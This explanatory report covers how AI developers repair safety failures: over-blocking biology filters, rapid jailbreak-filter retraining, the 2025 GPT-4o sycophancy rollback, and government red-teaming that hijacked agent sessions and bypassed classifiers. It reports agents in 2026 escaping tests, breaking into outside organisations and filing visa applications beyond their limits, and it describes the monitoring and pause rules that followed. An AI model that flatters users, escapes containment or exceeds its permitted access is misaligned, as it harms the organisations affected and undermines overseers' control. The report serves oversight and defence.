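Companies can make false alarms less disruptive for users. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Companies can also fix a filter that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent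 to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for dangerous content, but that wording is much less precise than the 85% figure.

### Updating a filter from a few examples

A company that has seen one attack needs to block similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was possible for six types of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks per type, and retrained a filter on these attacks and harmless requests.

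On average across three models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Another method, which blocked particular patterns of text, did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones. A test that only repeated the reported attack would have missed this difference. The retrained filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

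These were laboratory results, and Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a successful attack afterwards. In practice, somebody has to look for such attacks. In 2025 Anthropic was paying outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used on live traffic since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the system's filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's old method took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a less common language, and staff took over.

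Each harmful training example is paired with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request for help with illegal gambling and a request for advice on avoiding it, so that the filter does not learn to block every mention of gambling. After the update, Sangfor's filter caught 99% of harmful gambling requests, up from 43%, and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. Better training data can therefore reduce both kinds of error, whereas making an existing filter more sensitive catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

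Sangfor releases an update only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score combines missed attacks and false alarms. After six updates, the filter's results on six general safety tests were about the same as before or slightly better. The system handles only single questions and exchanges, so these results do not cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

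Sangfor deliberately kept the human confirmation at the start. Without it, someone could submit false reports and teach the filter to block legitimate requests.

Other systems learn more slowly. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) began with a detection rate of 3.3% and reached 80% after processing about 90 attacks. None of these results shows how long a fix keeps working once attackers adapt to it. *Beyond AUROC* explicitly excludes attackers who adapt to the detector and notes that earlier research found they can evade detection.

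### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a flattering version of GPT-4o passed the company's tests before OpenAI withdrew it. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

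Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Users' approval was a poor test for flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered. The update had also introduced users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so part of the training and part of the testing rewarded responses that users liked.

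OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were researching related problems, but the company's release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI said it would add one. It also said it would let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch even when the metrics look good, give more weight to expert testers, and offer some updates to volunteers first.

The new test is easier to verify than the broader promise to listen to uneasy staff, because OpenAI can run the test on every model and publish the scores. OpenAI published its account four days after the rollback began, so it could describe only what it intended to do. In May and June 2026, OpenAI staff again noticed odd behaviour, this time in agents under test, and the company again carried on. Different teams may have been involved, but evidently not everyone who needed to learn from 2025 had done so.

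### Flaws that government institutes found

Outside testers can help fix a flaw as well as report it. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take control of the user's session about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day. The attack needed several steps to work together, so blocking any one of them could have stopped it.

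Flaws in a model's safeguards took longer to fix. From May to August 2025, Britain's AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to new training for its classifiers.

By the end, AISI could still get past the whole system, but developing the attacks set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. Nobody can make this safeguard perfect, so this is a realistic kind of success.

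The two institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers and found weaknesses. Anthropic patched some individually, but one jailbreak, which disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, exposed a broader problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole type of attack. Patching only that jailbreak would have been quicker but might not have stopped attacks that used other encodings.

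These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish. They are still better evidence than a company's announcement that it has fixed its own mistake, because the institutes tested the repaired systems.

Companies are also automating this cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using AI to search for attacks on its browser agent, so that the company can patch the agent before criminals use them.

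### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

After agents got around the fixes it made in early July, OpenAI published a broader plan in August that assumes individual defences will fail. The plan puts high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls and bars them from reaching the internet directly or through another service.

The plan also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue work after a serious alert. Monitors now read agents' written reasoning during training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the test.

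OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but events in June showed that a warning alone is not enough. When OpenAI published the plan, it had not finished several other measures, including a tool to stop evaluations across the company and a scale for deciding which behaviour to escalate.

After its own incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work. Anthropic then built a classifier that detects when an agent tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person.

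Some of Anthropic's security work should not count as a response to the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was moving 150 product engineers to security. Anthropic says it started that effort in April and that most of the teams had finished by early summer. The incidents happened anyway because Anthropic had paid too little attention in that work to evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

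Later events showed that the repairs did not cover tests run outside OpenAI. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, AISI began tests in which models exceeded their limits. Better controls inside OpenAI could not have prevented this, because the tests ran on AISI's machines. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers.

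In August a Claude model filed visa applications on a real government website. It apparently had permission to use the internet, so a classifier that looks for escapes and unexpected connections might not have stopped it. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations, which was a stronger fix for that problem.

### How lessons reach other companies

OpenAI's disclosures prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and also gave it details for one of its simulated tests.

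Outside testers can also spread lessons between developers, because they work for several. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep agents off the internet by default, confirm that each task is solvable, and tell agents what they may not do. "You should not access the internet" is a better instruction than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. A tester that adopts these rules for Anthropic may find it easiest to use them for every developer. Claude broke into three organisations during tests by Irregular, which is preparing its own guidance.

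By October, OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic had all published warnings about impossible tasks, but not every tester had learned from them. That month, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website.

The Frontier Model Forum's private channel is open to six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn there only for safety and security, such as improving a filter or designing a test. Anthropic also planned to use the Forum to share its method for detecting nuclear misuse. When the Forum published its issue brief in May 2026, the sharing agreement did not include smaller developers or outside testers, but the Forum wanted to expand it.

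Companies withhold detailed accounts of their failures because these could help competitors, give plaintiffs evidence or reveal an attack that still works on another company's model. Richards and colleagues found that companies rarely explain their failures in public databases, so those databases don't supply the missing details.

Companies could share tests without exchanging all this information. A government institute could hold the details of an attack, run it against each developer's model and tell each company its own result. The attack would stay private, and no developer would see another's training methods. This would work best for jailbreaks and other flaws in a model. Management failures are easier to describe safely, so companies have less excuse for keeping them secret.

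### How to check that a company kept its promise

GovAI recommends that regulators follow up on fixes, but they can do this only if companies make specific promises. A regulator can't check a company's claim that it has "strengthened monitoring", for example. OpenAI's August plan is more specific, and regulators could devise a test for each of its main promises.

| Promise | Evidence that OpenAI kept it |
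| --- | --- |
| Monitor all work in which models use tools | The share monitored each month, compared with a full list of what was running |
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | Response times in unannounced drills, including at night |
| Pause work if staff cannot rule out a serious problem | A record of alerts and decisions, with a sample chosen by an outsider |
| Keep high-risk agents off the internet | Results of outside attempts to get past the controls |
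| Train models to stay within their limits | Scores on the new evaluation and on versions OpenAI has not seen |

OpenAI says that an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review this work. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover it. An outside body should assess the work after perhaps three months and again after a year, since staff may follow a new procedure closely at first and then start to make exceptions. That body could also keep a public list of unfinished measures, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does with its recommendations.

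Some checks can be done now. An outsider could replay the July records through OpenAI's current monitor to see whether it raises the alarm when the company says it would. To find out whether anyone would then stop the test, OpenAI would need to run a drill without telling the person on call that the emergency is fake.
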